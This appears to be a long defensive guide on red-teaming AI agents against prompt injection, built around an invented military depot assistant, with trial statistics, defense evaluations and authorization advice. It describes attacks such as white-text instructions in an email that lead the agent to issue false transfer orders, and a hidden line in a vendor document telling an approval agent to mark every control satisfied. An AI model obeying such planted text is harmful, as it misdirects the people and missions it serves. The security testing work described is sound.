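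Trials can easily depend on one another. If the tester types the same question 60 times, the search will normally return the same passages each time. The 30 percent retrieval rate in the chain means that 30 percent of questions bring up the email, so if the tester chose one of the other 70 percent, all 60 trials would fail. The chance of seeing no success is then about 70 percent, not the 16 percent expected from independent trials. The team should use many different questions and repeat each only a few times.

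A tester who rewrites the email after each failure breaks the assumption in another way. *Cortex* (2026) counts such a sequence as one trial with its own fixed budget. If the fifteenth rewrite succeeds, the tester records one successful 15-step attack, not a success rate of 1 in 15.

Testing the stages separately saves effort. If the team puts the email directly into the model's input, the model has a 20 percent chance of obeying it, and the chance that it never obeys in 20 trials is only about 1 percent. The team still needs some complete runs, because the stages may affect one another.

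### How the design of a test changes the rate

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which shows how much the choice of attacks matters. The tests used AgentDojo, an open framework from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters a planted instruction while doing an ordinary task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some tasks and measured them on held-out tasks, where the best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

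The model is long out of date, so we can't infer much about a current assistant from either figure. But both figures describe the same model, and a report that gave only the first would have been badly misleading.

CAISI also tried each of five malicious goals 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 percent on one attempt to 80 percent over all 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The actual rate was lower, probably because some combinations of goal and task hardly ever work, however often the attacker tries. The formula for repeated attempts therefore overstates the risk when a team applies it to an average of easy and hard cases. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), estimates the difficulty of each test item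 separately.

Averages also hide differences in severity. CAISI's five attack goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The depot should report separate rates for leaked stock figures and false orders.

Unequal numbers of attempts can make one attack look better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The first method had 392 attempts at each request, and the study counted the request as broken if the answer picked as most promising was harmful, while the second method had only one attempt. An attack that works 1 percent of the time per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98 percent of the time.

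The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants in the 2026 competition submitted 67,634 of their attempts for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2 percent of attempts or 12.8 percent of submissions. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate per attempt, they succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The medical pilot's 800 findings had no published denominator.

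An earlier competition, held in March and April 2025, drew almost 2,000 participants and 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Indirect injections succeeded 27.1 percent of the time and direct attacks 5.7 percent. These rates are shares of user sessions, while the 2026 rates are shares of attempts, so comparing them doesn't show how much models improved. When the organizers later reran a selection of attacks that had already worked on at least one model, ten tries were enough to break nearly every scenario on most models.

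Attackers who adapt to a defense raise the success rate further. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Two of them let through as few as 1 percent of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95 percent after an automated search adapted the attacks to the defense. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and in many of the tests the search received feedback after each attempt. A contractor who emails the depot and gets no reply would do worse, though one who can buy the same commercial assistant and practice on it might do as well.

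The measured success rate can depend on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. A check for refusal phrases alone counted 96.0 percent of the answers as successes, while a model that judged their content counted 2.7 percent. In one set of 50 answers, 31 only translated the request back into English.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors change the measured success rate. The measured rate is the true success rate times the share of real successes the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the judge's false alarm rate. If a judge catches 90 percent of successes and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of failures, a true rate of 3 percent is measured as 7.6 percent, and most of the counted successes are false alarms. The Depot 31 rule avoids nearly all of these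 false alarms.

### People, automated attackers and playbooks

A red team can write attacks by hand, let software generate them, or run a fixed script that imitates a known attack.

Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers were the most effective. On a selected subset of cases, they collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favors the human attackers because they came from a group of more than 500, so a depot's team of four shouldn't expect the same result. People are also slow, and few testers have the patience to run 299 trials.

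Automated tools are better for repeating trials. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* measures an agent's usefulness and its resistance to injection together, on any model the tester chooses. The government has released CAISI's extended test code as *agentdojo inspect*. Promptfoo has a set of checks arranged by ATLAS tactic and lists the tactics it can't test. A team that reports Promptfoo results should include that list.

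Automated attackers vary from run to run, just as their targets do. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a 400-run study of models attacking the same vulnerable system, Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85 percent of its runs. GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in 56 percent but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite would suit a team confirming a known weakness, and GPT-4o-mini would suit a team looking for new ones.

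Scripted emulation repeats a chosen attack step by step. MITRE's tool for this is Caldera, an open-source program that lets defenders run attacks from ATT&CK on their own networks. In March 2023, MITRE and Microsoft released Arsenal, a Caldera plugin for attacks on machine learning (MITRE, 2023). MITRE's *Arsenal* page shows that the plugin relies on attack libraries, most of which predate chatbots.

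In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter described playbooks for emulating prompt injection against an organization's chatbot. The code uses Ansible, a common tool for automating computer tasks, and lets the tester choose which model to attack. At that time, MITRE planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera through new plugins.

For the depot, the fixed playbook would be most useful after the first test. Once a person has found an attack email that succeeds, a script can resend it after every update to show whether its success rate has changed, but this won't show whether a new wording would succeed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes a similar point about fixed sets of attacks and favors competitions because human attackers keep adapting.

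### On a classified network

There seems to be no detailed public account of how the department runs these trials on its Secret network, so the limits below are inferences from what each method needs.

On a closed network, a public competition is impossible, and the vendor's own specialists may not have clearances. Many automated attackers also use a commercial model on the internet to write attacks or judge answers, so the team needs a model that already runs on the closed network. An open model may write weaker attacks, and the assistant's own model may refuse to write any. Rules such as the one about Depot 31 are more useful here because they don't need a model to judge the answers.

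The team can instead develop attacks outside, using invented documents, and carry the text in through the approved transfer process. The best target for practice is the same model version. If the team can't get it, it should practice on the most resistant model it can reach. In the 2026 competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44 to 81 percent of the time, while attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. If a carried-in attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the classified system can resist attacks, because nobody has adapted the attack to that system's documents and filters.

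Trials on a copy of the system and trials on the real system shouldn't share one total. If the team ran 300 trials on a copy and 40 on the real system, and no attack succeeded, the upper bound on the real system's attack success rate is about 7 percent, based on the 40 trials alone.

A log that records the full input may contain Secret passages. The log then needs the same protection as those passages, and the developers who must fix the fault may not be able to read it. If the classification rules allow it, the team could repeat the successful attack with invented documents on an unclassified copy of the system and give the developers the log from that run.

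### The finding record

A finding is useful if someone who wasn't there can repeat the test and judge its importance. Dziemian and colleagues defined each scenario by the user's harmless task, where the attacker's text goes, the harmful action and the criteria for success. A defense record needs those fields and several more. The results in this example are invented.

| Field | Entry for the sustainment assistant |
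|---|---|
| Finding | A contractor's email leads to a signed transfer order that nobody requested |
| System tested | Test copy with all four tools; model version, temperature, system prompt and search index listed in an attachment |
| Attacker's access | Can email the depot; has no account |
| User's task | 300 different questions about spare parts, written by supply staff who hadn't seen the email |
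| Success rule | The order system shows a signed order to Depot 31 |
| Steps and ATLAS labels (release 2026.07) | Email delivered (AML.T0093); instruction hidden in white text (AML.T0068); model follows it (AML.T0051.001); order tool called (AML.T0053) |
| Result | 9 of 300 requests, or 3.0%; 95% interval 1.6% to 5.6% |
| Result by stage | Email retrieved in 90 of 300; false order drafted in 18 of 90; order signed in 9 of 18 |
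| Comparison runs | Same questions and email without the hidden line: no orders to Depot 31 |
| Ordinary work | 94 of 100 harmless tasks completed without the planted email, 92 with it |
| Technical failures | 6 runs timed out; the team repeated them and left the originals out of the 300 |
| Effect on the mission | Each order could remove up to 12 pumps; mechanics expect grounded aircraft within a week |
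| Evidence | Location of the email, full inputs and tool logs, and who may open them |
| Not tested | Summaries of the morning's email, other wordings, and instructions that wait for a later request |
| Repeat the test if | The model, system prompt, search settings or tools change |

The counts by stage show where the evidence is limited. Officers signed 9 of 18 false orders, or 50 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 29 to 71 percent. If one officer reviewed all 18, the rate applies only to her, not to the depot's staff. The owner can also see from the entry on what the team didn't test that the rate is probably higher for the morning summary.

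The record describes how the attack works, but the attack email's text is stored with the restricted evidence, so managers can circulate the record without handing out a usable copy.

MITRE has a structured format for AI incident reports and can share the reports anonymously with a trusted community. Liaghati and Baker (2024), who then led ATLAS and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, also invited organizations to submit successful red-team exercises. The depot would need the department's permission to submit an exercise, and might get permission more easily for the steps and their labels than for the success rate.

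## Fixing, accepting or refusing the risk after a test

In the invented test of the sustainment assistant, 9 of 300 requests ended in a signed transfer order that nobody at the depot had asked for. The developers have to choose a fix, and an authorizing official has to decide whether to approve the assistant for use. The red team also has to test the fix with new attacks written to get around it.

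Retesting with only the old attacks would make most fixes look better than they are. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with several published defenses. Averaged over the defenses, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7 percent of the time, while attackers who could see each result and revise their text succeeded 41.8 percent of the time.

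### Training the model to resist

Model makers can train a model to ignore planted instructions by giving it examples of them. The depot can't do this to a commercial model, but it can switch to one that resists them better. Early results from this training were poor. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the rate rose to 96 percent after Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks to the model.

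The newest commercial models resist a single attack much better, but the attacker's chances rise with each further attempt. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 from Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's safety tests. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*.

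| Model and setting | One attempt | Many attempts | Many attempts, with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% on average | 13 of 40 scenarios after 200 | 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon, unrelated tool calls | Not given | 13 of 100 scenarios after 150; 34 after 320 | Not tested |

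These tests differ too much to rank the models, but they show that a model's resistance depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test but failed most of the time when it worked through a screen. The depot can therefore learn little from Anthropic's coding figures about an assistant that reads email.

The Google DeepMind test comes closest to the contractor's attack. Kurakin and colleagues had 16 AI agents work together on each scenario, sharing notes and copying one another's best attempts. The agents tried to make the target model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request. The researchers chose harmless goals because a model may refuse an obviously malicious action even after it has started following the attacker. A transfer order for 12 pumps also looks harmless, so the model's knowledge of security wouldn't stop it.

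Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted the attacks in only 1 of the 100 scenarios. This result matters to offices on closed networks, where an open model may be the easiest one to install. The test was also harsher than real use, because the attackers saw a score after every attempt and Google had switched off the defenses that normally surround its own models.

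Switching to a more capable model may not fix the problem, so the depot has to test the replacement. In the 2026 public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

### Filters, markings and checks on the output

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that inspects text before the main model acts on it. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters with an automated search that had access to each filter's confidence score. The search got past three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes that presented the harmful step as company policy. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer, because they stop careless attackers with few resources.

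Anthropic's figures are more encouraging. Its filters cut the number of coding scenarios the attacker broke from 13 to 4 for Opus 5, and from 23 to 15 for the older Opus 4.8. However, that attacker had practiced on earlier models, and one that practiced on Opus 5 with its filters running might do better.

Marking untrusted text is the easiest fix and the weakest. The developer puts special characters around outside text, or repeats the user's request after it, to help the model tell the outside text from the request. Nasr and colleagues beat both defenses more than 95 percent of the time with adapted attacks. Human attackers also beat the special characters 265 times. The depot can keep its labels around email, but they should carry no weight in a risk decision.

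*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defenses against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works well when the text to block is known exactly, as with a password. The depot's stock figures are harder to recognize, because "12" could be a quantity of pumps or a date.

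### Keeping untrusted text away from tool decisions

CaMeL, the design whose interpreter tracks where each value came from, divides the work between two models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a planning model writes the program and never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data but can't affect which steps run.

The contractor could still corrupt a value. Suppose the officer asks for an order in the quantity that a squadron's message requests. The quarantined model has to pull out that number, and an attacker who can write part of the message may imitate its layout so that the model picks up the wrong one. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks of this type, which succeeded 49.1 percent of the time with no defense:

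- With the two models separated but no rules on where data may go, 25.0 percent succeeded.
- With explicit rules on data, 23.1 percent succeeded.
- With strict tracking, which also covers cases where outside data decides which step runs, none succeeded.

The researchers add that writing complete rules is much harder in real settings than in a benchmark.

This kind of design makes agents less useful. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks rarely succeeded against agents protected by CaMeL or by DRIFT, another such design, but several of the protected agents finished fewer than half of their ordinary tasks even when nobody was attacking. *Learning to Inject* (2026) explains that agents lose usefulness because they commit to their steps before reading anything. For example, if the officer says "do what the colonel's email asks", a planner that can't read the email can't plan the steps.

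CaMeL's results may also depend on who builds it. *INFUSE* tested a simplified version of CaMeL for agents that run commands on a computer, and it didn't clearly reduce attack success. The paper limits that conclusion to its own version. An office that buys a product "based on CaMeL" should test that product rather than rely on the published results.

### Narrower permissions and human approval

The INFUSE researchers also tested Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. It cut the agents' success at ordinary tasks by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models measured, with no clear fall in successful attacks. Narrow permissions can still help, because limiting the assistant to one depot reduces the damage from an attack, which the success rate doesn't measure. The owner should judge this fix by what a successful attack can still do.

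Human approval should rank last among the fixes, because officers in the invented test signed half of the false drafts. A lighter form of approval may be a model that asks questions before it acts. In the *Learning to Inject* experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly asked for clarification first, which was incompatible with a benchmark that expected immediate action. *Learning to Inject* suggests training models to confirm sensitive operations. An attacker would then try to make the question sound routine, so this idea also needs an adaptive test before anyone relies on it.

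The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone and sees lasting value in fixed limits outside the model. For the depot, this suggests first blocking the order tool in any conversation that contains outside text, then narrowing the account's permissions. Filters and a more resistant model can be added after that.

### What reaches the official who signs

Each military service or defense agency has authorizing officials who decide whether its systems may operate. According to DoD, the official receives a package that a security control assessor has reviewed. For an AI system, the package should include the model's source and training background, a list of its software components where applicable, scan results and cybersecurity test results. The official can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, or refuse. A system with too little evidence may get only an authorization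 with conditions, and its owner has to list the gaps and the dates for closing them in a plan of action and milestones.

The same plan covers serious faults that nobody can fix before deployment. The official must either refuse the risk or record why the mission justifies it.

This package covers prompt injection poorly because software scans don't look for it. The depot's package could contain pages of clean scans, with the 3 percent result in an attachment. The red team should open the package with a one-page summary that gives the rate and its interval, the effect on the mission, what the team didn't test, and which fix it has retested. DoD concedes that no single standard defines sufficient evidence for an AI model. The official should therefore set a limit before the test, such as fewer than 1 percent of requests ending in a false order, so that the result can't influence the limit.

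Some tests need the real mail system or real officers. For these, the official can grant an interim authorization to test, which permits running the system in a live environment for a stated period and purpose. It doesn't cover ordinary work, such as 40 officers ordering parts through the assistant for six months.

Another component can reuse an authorization, which DoD calls reciprocity. The second official reviews the first one's evidence instead of repeating every test, and checks that it meets the needs of the new use. If a naval depot wanted the assistant, the tests of the hosting service and the order tool's code would still apply. The 30 percent retrieval rate and the rate at which officers caught false orders would not, because they depend on the first depot's documents and officers. The second official can also disagree with the first, as the Army did about NIPRGPT.

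### What should trigger a retest

DoD expects control reviews at least once a year, and scans whenever an owner adds a model. The authorizing official decides whether a new model also needs a new authorization, and should require one if the risk has changed. A red team can make that decision easier by listing in advance which changes would invalidate which test results.

| Change | Result that may no longer hold | Smallest useful retest |
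|---|---|---|
| New model version or model setting | How often the model obeys planted text | Repeat the saved attacks, then write new ones |
| New tool | What an obeyed instruction can do | Call the tool directly, then try it in pairs with the others |
| New data source | Who can write to the model's input | Plant harmless markers in the new source |
| Wider permissions | How much damage one success does | Redo the permission table |
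| Reuse by another component | Retrieval, and how well staff catch false orders | Repeat both stages with its documents and staff |
| A stronger attacking model | Every result in which an automated attack failed | Run a new automated search on the unchanged system |

The last retest is easy to overlook because nothing at the depot has changed, but a clean result becomes weaker evidence as better attackers become available. When Kurakin and colleagues used Google's smaller Gemini models as attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. With Argon itself as the attacker, it resisted in 87.

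Silent updates by vendors are the hardest case. The authorization process suits software that arrives as a file with a version number. The owner scans the file, records the version and can go back to the previous one. The same approach works if the department holds a copy of the model. But if a vendor runs the model and the depot's software only sends it text, the vendor can replace the model without changing the depot's code.

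Small changes to a model or its settings can make attacks much more likely to succeed. In Anthropic's coding test without added safeguards, the attacker broke 23 of 40 scenarios when Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting and 38 when it didn't. In another test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0, 30.4 and 43.9 percent of the time against the three variants of GPT-5.6. A vendor that moved the depot's requests from the most resistant variant to the least resistant would more than double the attackers' success rate. No public evidence shows that a vendor has done this to a defense customer, but the depot would have trouble noticing if one did.

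Vendors can also add AI to software that an office already uses. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a hospitality company whose human resources staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the application added Meta's AI.

The depot can reduce the problem with a contract that fixes the model version and requires, say, 30 days' notice of any change. It can also check for changes itself. Suppose the model obeyed the saved attack email in 20 of 100 tries on the day of the test. The depot could repeat those 100 tries every week and investigate if the count reached 30. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in 90 weeks, and each weekly check would catch a doubling of the rate about 98 percent of the time. The check would not cover other emails, which the new version might handle worse.

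A weekly check like this would suit the continuous authorization that DoD is developing, which replaces some periodic reviews with constant monitoring. As of July 2025, DoD and the CDAO were still working out what continuous authorization should require for AI.

### The dispute over pace

Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, says authorization can take up to two years, so software and models may be out of date before anyone can use them, Edwards reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to speed adoption by removing bureaucratic barriers. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told a conference in October that the Army can't "shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears," MeriTalk reported. He argued that enemies will use it whatever the Army decides.

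Supporters of faster approval also argue that delay pushes staff toward commercial chatbots outside the department's control. Task Force Lima took this concern seriously enough to recommend secure alternatives. The WhatsApp case shows how easily this happens, but it is a civilian example, and there seems to be no public count of how many troops do the same.

Approving new models quickly can also improve security, because newer models can be harder to attack. In Anthropic's coding test, with reasoning on and no added safeguards, 7.03 percent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56 percent against Opus 5. If an office takes two years to approve a model, its troops may be using one that is far easier to attack than the current version.

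The opposing argument is that the department has deployed these tools faster than it can test them. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in May that AI users had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year. The starting figure probably leaves out many NIPRGPT users, so the real growth was smaller but still fast. The bluntest version of the argument, an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, warns that routine use wears down security discipline and that training won't prevent it. The author cites no incident on GenAI.mil and argues that the absence of a catastrophic breach so far proves little.

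Meanwhile, in a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth cut the department's independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He described some of its work as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office mainly oversees large programs, so it would probably never have looked at a depot's assistant. But the CDAO had named it to help find better ways to test generative AI, and Maven's move to a formal program could add to its work. No public evidence shows that the cuts prevented a particular test.

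Whether the two sides conflict depends on what takes up the two years. The trials described for the sustainment assistant would take a small team a few weeks. If most of the delay is paperwork, the department could shorten it without testing less. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the two years.

Officials are counting on automation to speed up the paperwork for authorizing systems. In ExecutiveGov's *Government Leaders Discuss Using AI to Streamline ATO Review*, a Marine Corps team leader says automation lets the service's authorizing official approve a package within 24 hours. That figure seems to cover the final review and not the months of preparation before it. The department's pilot of AI agents for compliance paperwork has the same aim.

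Dave McKeown, then the Pentagon's chief information security officer, went further in September 2025, suggesting that vendors could submit standard security documents for AI to check before it grants the authority to operate. Such an agent would read text written by outsiders and could approve their products. A vendor could hide a line in its security plan telling any software that reads it to mark every control as satisfied. The department should red-team an approval agent as it would any other agent, and a person should still sign each authorization.

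### Three options for the sustainment assistant

The depot's official can let the assistant read but not act, let it act only with approval, or withhold it. All the figures here come from the invented example.

| | Read-only | With approvals | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the tested system | Remove the order, message and web tools | Block the order tool after outside text; an officer sends each message; restrict the web tool | None |
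| Signed false orders caused by the hidden line | None through the assistant | About 0.3% of requests, as a forecast | None |
| Main remaining risk | False claims, missing messages and answers that add up to a secret | The same, plus careless signatures | Staff use other tools |
| What officers lose | Drafting and sending | Some convenience | Everything |

Making the assistant **read-only** removes the attack that the team measured. The depot also has to remove the web tool and stop the software that displays answers from loading outside images, because both can leak stock figures. But the search still returned the contractor's email for 90 of the 300 requests, and the finding record has no figure for how often a false claim changed an answer, so the official should ask for a test of that. The official also needs the result of the aggregation test. If ordinary questions produce an assessment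 that should be Secret, taking away tools won't help, and the depot has to remove one of the data sources or withhold the assistant.

**Approvals** need to include more than the officer's signature, because the tested system already required one and 9 of 18 false drafts got through. The case for this option depends on the block, which should cut the rate of false orders from 3 percent to about 0.3 percent. At 50 requests a week, that would still mean about eight false orders a year, each for up to 12 pumps, if the contractor's email stayed in circulation. The team didn't test the morning email summary, but the same calculation gives a rate of 1 percent for it, right at the official's limit.

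The 0.3 percent is also only a forecast. Even if it is correct, the team has just a 41 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a successful attack, which it needs to support a claim of less than 1 percent. Allowing one success in 473 trials raises the chance of passing to just under 60 percent. It would be more efficient to attack the block directly, since it is ordinary software, and to test separately how many false orders the officers catch.

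**Withholding** is the right choice for the assistant as first built, with one account for 30 depots and a message tool that needs no approval. It is also right if the developers can't make the block work or the vendor won't fix the model version. Withholding has drawbacks that the red team's report won't show. Officers will go on reading hundreds of emails by hand, and some may paste them into whatever chatbot they have.

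Given these results, a reasonable official would refuse the original version and authorize the read-only one with conditions, provided that the aggregation test finds no problems. The conditions would name the model version, require the weekly check, set a date for the false-claim test and end the authorization if the depot adds a tool without a retest. The depot could then apply to switch on the order tool, with its block, once the team has spent a week trying to bypass that block.
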